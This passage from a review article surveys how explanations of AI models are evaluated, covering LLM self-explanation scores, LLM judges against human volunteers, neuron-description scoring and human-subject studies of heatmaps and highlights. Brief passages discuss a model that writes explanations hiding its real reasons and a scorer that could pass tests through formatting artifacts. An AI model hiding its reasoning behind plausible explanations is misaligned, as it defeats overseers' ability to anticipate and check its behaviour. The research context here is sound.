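Results also varied greatly between datasets. Average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so readers would have predicted the model better without its explanations. A separate test on questions about social stereotypes also gave low scores, 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

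The income data give little support for the idea that models mislead in order to hide socially awkward reasons. Misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to put complicated judgements into words. Some individual cases still look bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white executive who had never married, then a low one for an otherwise identical executive who was black and divorced. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so this pair alone can't show which mattered.

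Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The team estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. They measured 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

NSG also needs answers that a predictor can match exactly. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

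### People and language-model judges on similar questions

No people took part in the NSG experiments. Hong and Roth gave much the same task to 28 volunteers and two language-model judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Most of the volunteers used language models often, but few knew much about explainable AI.

They were particularly interested in where the related questions come from. Language models wrote three sets. The other four are *pragmatic perturbations*, edits inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation:

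- Flip an assumption: "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a France with a president.
- Swap a word for a close relative: "car" becomes "sports car".
- Change the strength of a claim: "all birds" becomes "some birds".
- Add context: "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes a question about a large wild tiger.

Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. People improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Practice could also have helped, since they saw the explanations in a second round. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

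The gap between judges and people comes partly from the scoring. Judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error, while people had to choose yes or no. The table shows the effect for related questions written by GPT-4. The judges read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, and people saw a smaller sample that also included explanations written after the answer.

| | Share of questions attempted | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on those attempted |
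|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 57% → 91% | 48% → 81% | 84% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 77% → 92% | 66% → 81% | 86% → 88% |
| People | 100% → 100% | 46% → 47% | 46% → 47% |

The explanations mainly led the judges to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. If each judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33 for GPT-3.5, and about 7 instead of 15 for GPT-4.1. Both gains would still have been larger than people's.

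On yes/no guesses, the judge matched people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, where chance would give 50%. These figures are consistent with the weaker judge's results. Averaging the published breakdown for GPT-4.1 gives about 57% in both rounds, so the stronger model was no better at standing in for a person. These results are much worse than those Chen, Zhong and colleagues reported for GPT-4, but their readers had an easier task. They judged what an explanation logically implied, and could set a question aside if the explanation implied nothing about it.

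The volunteers' notes suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Some people changed a correct guess to a wrong one because of details like this.

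The gains also depended on the type of question. People improved most, by six points, on questions that added context. The stronger judge gained almost nothing from GPT-4's explanations on these questions, because it was already right about 80% of the time. A researcher who used only the judge would have dropped the questions on which people improved most. The human figures are rough, though, with 100 guesses per question type.

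### Descriptions of a model's internal units

Researchers also use language models to describe other models' internal parts, such as artificial neurons, whose outputs rise and fall as the model reads a text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way to score these descriptions. GPT-4 reads texts on which a neuron is active and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activity at each word of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI published descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

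EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, illustrates a weakness of this score with a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. Suppose the test text is "don't stop", followed by "the bus stop sign". The unit's real activity is 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the description predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, so its score, the correlation between the two, is 0.63. If the test texts contain no other use of "stop", the same description scores a perfect 1. The score therefore tends to favour descriptions that cover everything the unit responds to, even if they are too broad.

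Most recent work describes the units of *sparse autoencoders*. These are networks that re-express a model's internal activity using many units, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each stands for one idea. With so many units to score, the original method became expensive. Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five cheaper scores. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two systems that dominate current practice are OpenAI's and EleutherAI's, and the second costs roughly 150 times less. Four scores are in common use:

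- *Simulation* is the original method.
- In *detection*, a language model reads the description and decides which passages would activate the unit.
- In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the description.
- In *purity*, it labels ordinary passages by how well they fit the description, and the score is high if the unit is most active on those that fit.

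*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of detection. For each unit, GPT-4o-mini sorts 14 passages, ten of them random and four from texts that activate the unit. If none of the random passages activates the unit, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on ten of the 14, or 71%.

These scores also depend heavily on choices unrelated to the unit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random sample drawn from it, the model that wrote the description and the description's wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, which researchers usually want to compare. For simulation on a small model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Average scores looked stable, but the ten highest-scoring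 units in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another little more than they would by chance. Detection was the steadiest score. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when only the description's wording changed.

A scorer might also succeed without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 units in GPT-2. Because of how the software placed the marks, passages that did not activate the unit had 3.6 marked words on average, compared with 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. A person would probably never notice the number of marks, but a scorer trained on such data could learn to use it.

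The language models do not seem to have exploited this. When Chen evened out the marks, the accuracy of the one original scorer available for retesting changed by only 0.001. The study also does not show that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong. But a score means little unless it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the description. A good check is to shuffle the descriptions between units. On new texts without these clues, one scorer's correlation with the real activity was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

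### Predicting behaviour without describing its cause

A description can predict a unit's activity perfectly and still be wrong about what the unit does. A unit might respond to every French word while other units make the model produce French. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions from Bills and colleagues by checking whether each neuron responded to the texts its description covered, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used the concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no such effect. Intervention scoring, one of the scores from Paulo and colleagues, tests for causal effects by changing a unit's activity and rating how well a description accounts for the result. This method helped explain some units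 that the other scores had missed.

Self-explanations have the same problem, and NSG's realistic questions are a disadvantage here. In the breast cancer data, older patients have usually gone through menopause, so if a model relies only on age but cites menopause, its explanation will still predict most of its answers. Changing age alone would expose the mistake, but it would also produce patients who could not exist, like the impossible census records Burger found among LIME's neighbours.

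Mayne and colleagues argue for judging explanations by prediction because people mainly use explanations to anticipate what a model will do. This argument is strongest for cases like those tested, where the model had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. A model trying to conceal its reasons could write explanations that predict its ordinary answers well and fail only in the cases that matter. Those failures would barely change an average over thousands of routine questions.

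## Studies that compare automatic scores with human results

Anyone who picks an explainer by its automatic score assumes that explanations with better scores help people more. The human studies of SimEvals supported this assumption for scores from simulated users trained on the specific task. Researchers use scores based on deletion, pointing or stability for all kinds of tasks, and several teams have compared these scores with how well people did with the same explanations.

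### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed people a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people saw only this, while others also saw a heatmap or the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the classifier's internal features.

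The three kinds of heatmap came from GradCAM, Extremal Perturbation and a salient-object detector. GradCAM is one of the explainers in SMERF. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the output for the class as high as possible. The salient-object detector is a separate network that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.

The study had 320 lay users, about half tested on ImageNet and half on Stanford Dogs, a harder collection of 120 breeds. Each user worked with one kind of explanation and answered 30 scored questions. The table shows their average accuracy.

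| What people saw | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people were significantly more accurate with similar images than with GradCAM or the object detector, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three heatmaps. On dogs, people were significantly less accurate with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. Two thirds of the test images had a wrong label, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's average on the dogs.

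A third of the images were adversarial, meaning that the experimenters had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated results without these images, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. Similar images were then the best explanation for dogs, at 82.9%, slightly better than the 81.1% for the classifier alone with a rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence. The ranking of the explanations therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the people.

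On ImageNet, the same calculation gave 80.8% for the classifier alone and 84.8% for people who saw only its confidence. Heatmaps raised the latter figure to about 87–89%. These included the object detector's heatmaps, so part of the benefit did not come from showing what the classifier relied on.

Nguyen and colleagues compared automatic scores with human accuracy on 150 unaltered, correctly classified images from each dataset. They scored each GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmap with the pointing game, with IOU, and with a pass mark of 0.5 on IOU. All three scores are higher when the heatmap covers the object that a person would look for. For GradCAM on ImageNet, their correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For the other three combinations of explainer and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

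These correlations compare images within one explainer, so they show whether people did better on the photographs where GradCAM found the object, not whether explainers with higher scores help people more. Some heatmaps had only two viewers, which makes the measure of accuracy noisy and weakens any correlation. With 150 images, a correlation must be above about 0.16 to be distinguishable from chance, so GradCAM's two higher correlations probably reflect a real but small relation.

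The small relation makes sense because heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, so they gave people little help in telling right labels from wrong ones. People also accepted many correct labels when the heatmap had missed the object.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who used similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance.

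### Recognising a face from the marked pixels

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) gave people and a network the same partly hidden images. They found that quality metrics computed without humans did not correlate with those based on human results.

The network classified emotions in photographs of faces. For ten photographs and three explainers, the experimenters uncovered the pixels that each explainer ranked highest, going from 5% of the image to 60% in ten steps. At each step, 62 crowdworkers said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. The automatic score measured how well the network did on the same images, which makes it a form of insertion test.

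People did best with guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. LRP came second and plain gradients last. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The order varied in the network's results, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

Although they conclude that the two kinds of metric are uncorrelated, Biessmann and Refiano report no correlation coefficient. Three explainers are too few for a reliable one, because two random rankings of three items match exactly one time in six. The study does show that the automatic score couldn't distinguish between explainers that clearly differed in their effects on people.

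The human result is harder to interpret. A person needs to see the mouth to recognise a smile, whether or not the network used it. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and edges make a face easy to recognise. An edge detector that ignored the network might therefore have done well in the human test too, as one did in Tomsett's deletion test. The network's results are also less reliable because the inputs are strange, as is usual in such tests.

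### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured something closer to understanding. People studied images with the classifier's outputs and a heatmap, then predicted its outputs on new images without heatmaps. The design was nearly the same as in Pruthi's study with people, but each group had 30 people instead of ten.

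Participants had three sessions, each with five images to study and seven to predict. If $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, $\psi^{(0)}$ a person who has studied them without, and $f$ the classifier, then the usefulness of the explanations is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)},$$

which the team combined over the three sessions. A value of 1.2 means 20% more correct predictions than without explanations. Different people took part in each condition, so practice cannot explain a gain.

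The team collected data from 1,150 people and analysed the 723 who passed its checks. One task was based on Ribeiro's huskies and wolves, and its classifier, like Ribeiro's, relied on the background. Another used two families of leaves that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the control condition, people saw a heatmap of eye-catching regions, computed without the classifier. Stars mark explainers that did significantly better than no explanation.

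| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky images, people without explanations matched the classifier's answer about 62% of the time, and people with GradCAM did so about 82% of the time. People can therefore learn a good deal about a classifier from heatmaps, at least when it relies on something as simple as snow, but none of the heatmaps helped on the fox images.

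Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by the deletion score, and found a weak, possibly negative relation. On the husky and leaf datasets, the least useful explainers were among the most faithful by this measure. Colin and colleagues call the result alarming because researchers use such scores to decide which explainers are better.

With only six explainers per task, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderate positive or negative correlation could go undetected. The deletion score is also an unreliable measure of faithfulness, and a different measure might have matched the human results more closely.

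Colin and colleagues did find that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, as measured by a network built to approximate human judgements of similarity. If a heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know what about the ears matters. This explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the heatmaps fail on the foxes, so it needs to be tested on new tasks.

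Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared seven automatic scores with human results. They showed 166 graduates in information or communication technology three photographs of one kind of object, with heatmaps, and asked them to estimate how often the classifier recognised such objects. Estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points with GradCAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. GradCAM's advantage over the other two was statistically significant but small. Guided backpropagation, however, had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores.

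The same study tested whether people's estimates were better for objects whose heatmaps had better scores. The relationship was significant for 12 of the 21 combinations of score and explainer. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven. Deletion and a version of the pointing game were the only scores for which better values were never significantly associated with worse estimates.

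There are two reasons to be cautious about the reversals. First, each analysis covered only twelve kinds of object, and adding participants doesn't change that. If the classifier's accuracy on one object happened to be easy to guess, every score that was high for that object would look useful. Second, the two scores for how concise a heatmap is rank the three explainers in opposite orders, which suggests that Kares and colleagues may have taken high values of one score to mean what low values mean. If that score was sparseness, two of the seven reversals would be expected results.

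### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ for another outcome. For a mushroom that a model calls poisonous, it might say that the model would call it edible if it had no smell. In March 2026, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven automatic scores for such explanations with people's ratings:

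- *Sparsity* counts the features that change.
- *Proximity* adds up the sizes of the changes.
- *Closeness* is the distance from the changed case to the nearest training examples.
- *Diversity* measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- *Oracle score* is high if a second model also assigns the changed case to the new class.
- *Trust score* compares the distance to training examples of the new class with the distance to those of other classes.
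- *Completeness* is the share of the most important features, according to SHAP, that the explanation changes.

The 167 participants rated 85 explanations on data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and each explanation received about 24 ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers mostly rose and fell together, so the team averaged them into one quality score.

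Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this average (0.31), accounting for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Some correlations were much larger within a single dataset. In the mushroom dataset, several scores that measure the number or size of changes correlated negatively with ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with them (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant in the heart disease dataset.

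These correlations are weak, and their direction is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number meant approval. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the correlations as if a high number meant approval, but don't say whether they reversed the scale. If they didn't, people liked explanations with a high trust score slightly less.

Researchers often report several scores together, assuming that each adds information. Liedeker and colleagues tested this assumption by training models to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. They used $R^2$ to measure how well the models predicted ratings of explanations held out of training. $R^2$ is 0 for always guessing the average rating and negative for anything worse. Random forests, the best of the five types of model, averaged −0.47, and linear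 models averaged −1.25. The paper's detailed example is predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best random forest reached 0.33 with three scores and did worse with more.

The team concludes that the scores don't complement one another, but the small sample could explain the result at least as well. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, so a model was trained on 20 to 24 of them, using up to seven scores. Under those conditions, even useful scores can make predictions worse. The team estimates that the study could reliably detect only large effects within a dataset. They argue that a score with a weaker relation to ratings would be of little practical use, which is reasonable if the goal is to replace human raters.

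### Training a score on human ratings

Researchers can train a new score to predict what people think of an explanation if existing scores don't. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built one called PASTA in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They had 24 people rate 20 explainers' explanations of 1,000 images, which produced 633,000 ratings, or about 26,000 per person.

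For PASTA, raters answered six questions about explanations of images. Two asked whether the explanation matched how they would explain the image themselves and whether they could trust it. Two asked how easy it was to understand, for them and for people in general. The last two asked how much the explanation changed when the image was altered. PASTA predicts the answers by passing the image with its heatmap through an existing vision-language model and training a small network on the output.

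On images and explainers that were not in the training data, PASTA's rank correlation with the raters' most common answer was about 0.50 for the first two questions and 0.25 or less for the other four. A single rater's correlation with that answer was about 0.84 on the first two questions, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the rater's own vote counted toward the most common answer. PASTA is therefore not close to being able to replace a rater, but on the first two questions it does better than any of the scores in the counterfactual study did overall.

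Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared PASTA with an earlier benchmark that measures how far a heatmap is from one that imitates human attention. They describe the two rankings as consistent. Both rank guided backpropagation clearly last, but the earlier benchmark ranks an explainer called RISE above GradCAM, while PASTA puts GradCAM slightly ahead (3.15 against 3.11).

A further experiment shows what happens when an explainer optimises this score. RISE covers parts of an image at random and favours the masks that keep the classifier's output high. Kazmierczak and colleagues rated each mask by

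$$w=\lambda\,S_{\text{PASTA}}+(1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{output}},$$

where $S_{\text{output}}$ is the classifier's output for the class and $\lambda$ sets how much the predicted human rating counts. Mixing in some of the rating made the heatmaps slightly more precise. With $\lambda=1$, the classifier no longer had any influence, and the heatmaps marked regions of no relevance and left out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues recommend using PASTA together with a faithfulness score. That seems essential, because a score trained on what people find convincing measures plausibility.

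Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, combine automatic scores with human ratings in a method called REX, which withholds a model's prediction when the explanation looks poor. A small classifier learns from the ratings to recognise poor explanations, using the attribution itself and its scores for faithfulness and stability.

Five people who knew football each rated 1,050 SHAP explanations for a model that estimates the chance of a goal from a shot. REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 53% for an adapted version of PASTA and 46% for the model's confidence in its prediction. The comparison with PASTA is not quite fair, because the adaptation left out PASTA's vision-language model, which is not useful for tables of numbers.

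REX did better on five other datasets, with figures between 67% and 99%, but a program had simulated the human judgements in those datasets. The simulated judgements also depended partly on faithfulness and stability, which REX received as inputs. The 64% figure is therefore a better estimate of how well REX predicts real people's judgements, though it may be slightly high because Stradiotti and colleagues dropped explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly.

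### Scores that did predict human results

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018; not an author of the image study) is an early study of text classifiers. People saw a text with its most relevant words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. Their results had a moderate positive correlation with scores based on deleting words, but other factors also affected their judgements.

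The difference in tasks may explain why the deletion score did better here than in Colin's study. If deleting "dreadful" changes the classifier's output, "dreadful" is probably a good clue for a person who has to guess that output from the highlighted words. Colin's participants had to work out a rule from heatmaps and apply it to new images, and the deletion score doesn't measure how easy a rule is to learn.

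The score most strongly related to human results copies the human task almost exactly. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) examines how easily people can understand individual units inside image networks. In earlier experiments, people saw some images that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images activates it more.

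The automatic version replaces the person with a measure of how alike two images look. For a new image $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If $q^+$ is the right choice and $q^-$ the wrong one, the estimated chance of choosing correctly is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\bigr),$$

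where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose $q^+$ has similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two sets of examples, and $q^-$ has 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.4 and −0.1, so the program would probably choose correctly. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

Across 767 units, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because each unit had only about 30 human answers, even a perfect score would have reached a correlation of about 0.82. When both measures were averaged over each network, their correlation was 0.98.

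Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict how hard untested units would be for people. In two networks, they picked the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, and recruited 236 people to try them. The correlation between the score and the human results was 0.85. Choosing extreme cases raises the correlation, but people did find the units easy or hard as predicted.

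This success has two limits. The method can be applied without human participants, but its similarity measure was trained on people's judgements of which images look alike. The human task also mostly tests visual similarity, so the score predicts whether people will match the images correctly, but not necessarily whether they could describe what the unit does.

### What counts as the human result

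These studies differ in what they counted as human results. The table leaves out PASTA and REX, which were trained on the ratings they predict.

| Study | What people did | What varied | Relation with automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Judged whether a label was right | 150 images for each explainer and dataset | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Biessmann and Refiano | Recognised an emotion | 3 explainers | No consistent match |
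| Colin and colleagues | Learned to predict a classifier | 6 explainers in each of 3 tasks | Weak, perhaps negative |
| Kares and colleagues | Estimated a classifier's accuracy | 12 kinds of object per explainer | Mixed |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Rated explanations | 85 explanations | 0.31 for one score, under 0.1 for six |
| Nguyen (text, 2018) | Guessed a classifier's output | Explanations of text classifiers | Moderate |
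| Zimmermann and colleagues | Chose the image that activates a unit | 767 units | 0.80 |

How people rate an explanation is a separate measure from how well they perform with it. In the study by Kares and colleagues, people were equally satisfied with all three kinds of heatmap and trusted them equally, although GradCAM made their estimates more accurate. Hase and Bansal also found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict the students' accuracy. The counterfactual study is therefore evidence about which explanations people like, but not about whether the same scores predict which explanations help them. The same limitation applies to any score trained on ratings.

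Four teams using different tasks looked for a strong, dependable relation between general scores and human performance, and none found one. Such a relation is therefore unlikely, though the studies are too small to rule out any relation at all. The human results also vary too much from task to task for any fixed ranking of explainers to match them. GradCAM was the most useful explainer for the huskies but didn't help with the foxes, and showing people similar images improved their performance on ImageNet but worsened it on the full set of dogs.

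In the studies with positive results, the score measures something close to what people had to do. Plumb's user study also fits this pattern, because its task was very close to what neighbourhood fidelity measures. The seven studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this similarity explains the results, but it is the best guide available to when a score will work.

A more decisive test would compare many explainers on one task. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one explainer on one of their tasks costs about $50, so testing thirty would cost about $1,500. With thirty explainers, a correlation of 0.36 would be statistically significant.

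## Document matching: an explanation that made people less accurate

In several of the image studies, explanations made no measurable difference to people. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations can also make people worse at their task. The team had experience scoring explanations. Kim and Talwalkar built SMERF, Chen led the work on SimEvals, and Pruthi led the work on student models.

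The study concerned jobs that involve matching one document to another. A journal editor looks for the reviewer whose past papers best fit a submission, and a recruiter looks for the CV that best fits a job. A model often shortens the list of candidates by giving each one a similarity score, but the score doesn't show the editor or recruiter what to look at.

### Finding the right article

Editors are hard to recruit for experiments, so Kim and colleagues used a simpler task. Participants saw a short news summary and had to pick which of three articles it described. Each article came with a similarity score from a language model. In one example, about a refugee camp in Syria, the scores were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72.

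Everyone answered 16 questions, with up to three minutes for each and a bonus for quick correct answers. The articles covered different topics in the four easy questions, but in the twelve hard ones they shared a topic and differed only in small details. If a summary fitted all three articles, the team added a detail to it that appeared only in the right one. For a summary about a volcano in Chile, the detail was that volcanic flows had made the rivers rise.

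The right article had the highest score in every easy question but in only 33.3% of the hard ones, the same rate as guessing at random among three articles.

A control group saw only the summary, articles and scores. Four other groups also saw highlights in the articles:

- **SHAP** coloured words that raised the similarity score cyan and words that lowered it pink, with darker shades for larger effects.
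- **BERTSum**, a program that summarises texts, marked three key sentences in each article.
- **Co-occurrence**, a method built for this task, took each sentence of the summary and marked the three article sentences that shared the most wording with it. Phrases that matched exactly had the darkest shade.
- **Semantic**, also built for this task, worked in the same way but chose sentences by similarity of meaning, which it measured with another language model.

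The table shows the results on hard questions. The p-values are for the difference in accuracy from the control group.

| | Accuracy | Average time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46.6% | 41.7 s | |
| SHAP | 35.2% | shorter than control | 0.0016 |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 48.9 s | 0.0056 |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 32.9 s | 0.003 |
| Always choosing the highest score | 33.3% | | |

The control group got an average of 5.6 of the twelve hard questions right, the SHAP group 4.2 and the semantic group 7.0. The co-occurrence group also did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003) and answered faster. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly on easy questions.

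These results are fairly solid. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Of the 275 people recruited online, 271 passed the attention checks, which left about 54 in each group. All four p-values were below about 0.013, the threshold for significance when making four comparisons.

### Felt and measured helpfulness

Most participants in every group with highlights, including the two groups whose accuracy had fallen, said the highlights were helpful. They had little basis for judging this, since each person saw only one kind of highlight and never learned how they would have done without it.

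The groups differed more clearly when the questions were more specific. When Kim and colleagues asked which information had helped most, most participants in the other three groups named the highlights, but the SHAP group had no clear favourite. SHAP users also agreed most strongly that there were too many highlights.

Even people who have tried two kinds of explanation may prefer the less useful one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI gave its answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of similar plates. People noticed the AI's errors more often with the photographs, but they preferred the lists and trusted them more. In a parallel experiment,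 where people only had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred and trusted the photographs instead.

*The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) found the same gap with newer systems. Some people who checked AI-written text for errors said that explanations reduced their effort, but adding explanations to the highlights did not measurably improve accuracy.

### The automatic test behind the choice of SHAP

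Kim and colleagues considered three explainers: SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. To choose one, they measured how far the distribution of each explainer's importance numbers was from a distribution of random numbers, averaging over 50 random sets. SHAP's distribution was the farthest. They also looked at the highlights and found SHAP's the most meaningful.

This test can reject an explainer whose numbers look like noise, but it can't show whether the large numbers are on the right words. Suppose an explainer gives "river" 0.8 and "the" and "of" 0.1 each. Swapping the numbers for "river" and "the" would ruin the explanation but leave the distribution unchanged. An explainer that put all its weight on the first word of every article would also pass, because its numbers would look very different from noise.

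The test also did not involve the matching task, so it could not have shown that SHAP would lower people's accuracy. The team describes it as a simple way to pick one representative method, not as evidence that SHAP would help. Training a SimEvals agent to find the right article would have been a more relevant test, although too many highlights might not hinder an agent the way they hinder people.

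### Why the highlights may have hurt

Kim and colleagues point out that SHAP marks what matters to the model, which may not be what a person needs. In the volcano article, neither SHAP nor BERTSum clearly marked the passage about the rivers, while both purpose-built methods did.

The model's failure on hard questions suggests a more specific mechanism, though the experiment did not test it. SHAP shows which words moved an article's score. On two thirds of the hard questions, the model gives the highest score to a wrong article, and the words that raised that score may well be ones that all three articles share, such as "volcano" and "Chile". Even a perfectly faithful explanation would then draw the reader's attention to what the articles have in common instead of the differences the reader needs to find.

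The SHAP group's accuracy is close to what people would get by always choosing the top-scoring article, which fits this interpretation. But random choices would give the same accuracy, so this doesn't show that people followed the model. Counting how often they chose the top-scoring article would be a better test.

BERTSum is a reason for doubt, because its highlights lowered accuracy almost as much even though they don't depend on the similarity scores. People may concentrate on highlighted text and miss details elsewhere. That would explain both results, but the BERTSum group took longer than the control group, and people who skip most of the text would probably take less time.

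The questions probably also favoured the purpose-built methods, because the team put the deciding detail into the summary and these methods search the article for each sentence of the summary. When an editor chooses between two reviewers, the deciding detail may not appear in the submission.

The experiment tested only one explainer and showed its numbers without processing them to reduce clutter. Highlighting only the few most important words might have done less harm. The participants were crowdworkers reading news stories, and experienced editors or recruiters might use the highlights differently.

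### Tasks about the model and tasks about the world

Predicting a model's output and changing the input to get a different output are both tasks about the model. Finding the right article is a task about the world, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from SimEvals, shows why an explanation may help with the first kind of task and not the second.

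Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$ and $g(x)$ the model's output. The model is wrong whenever $f(x)\neq g(x)$. An explainer such as SHAP works only from $g$ and $x$. Chen and colleagues prove two results about such explanations:

1. If people can't see the output, the explanation can help them predict $g(x)$.
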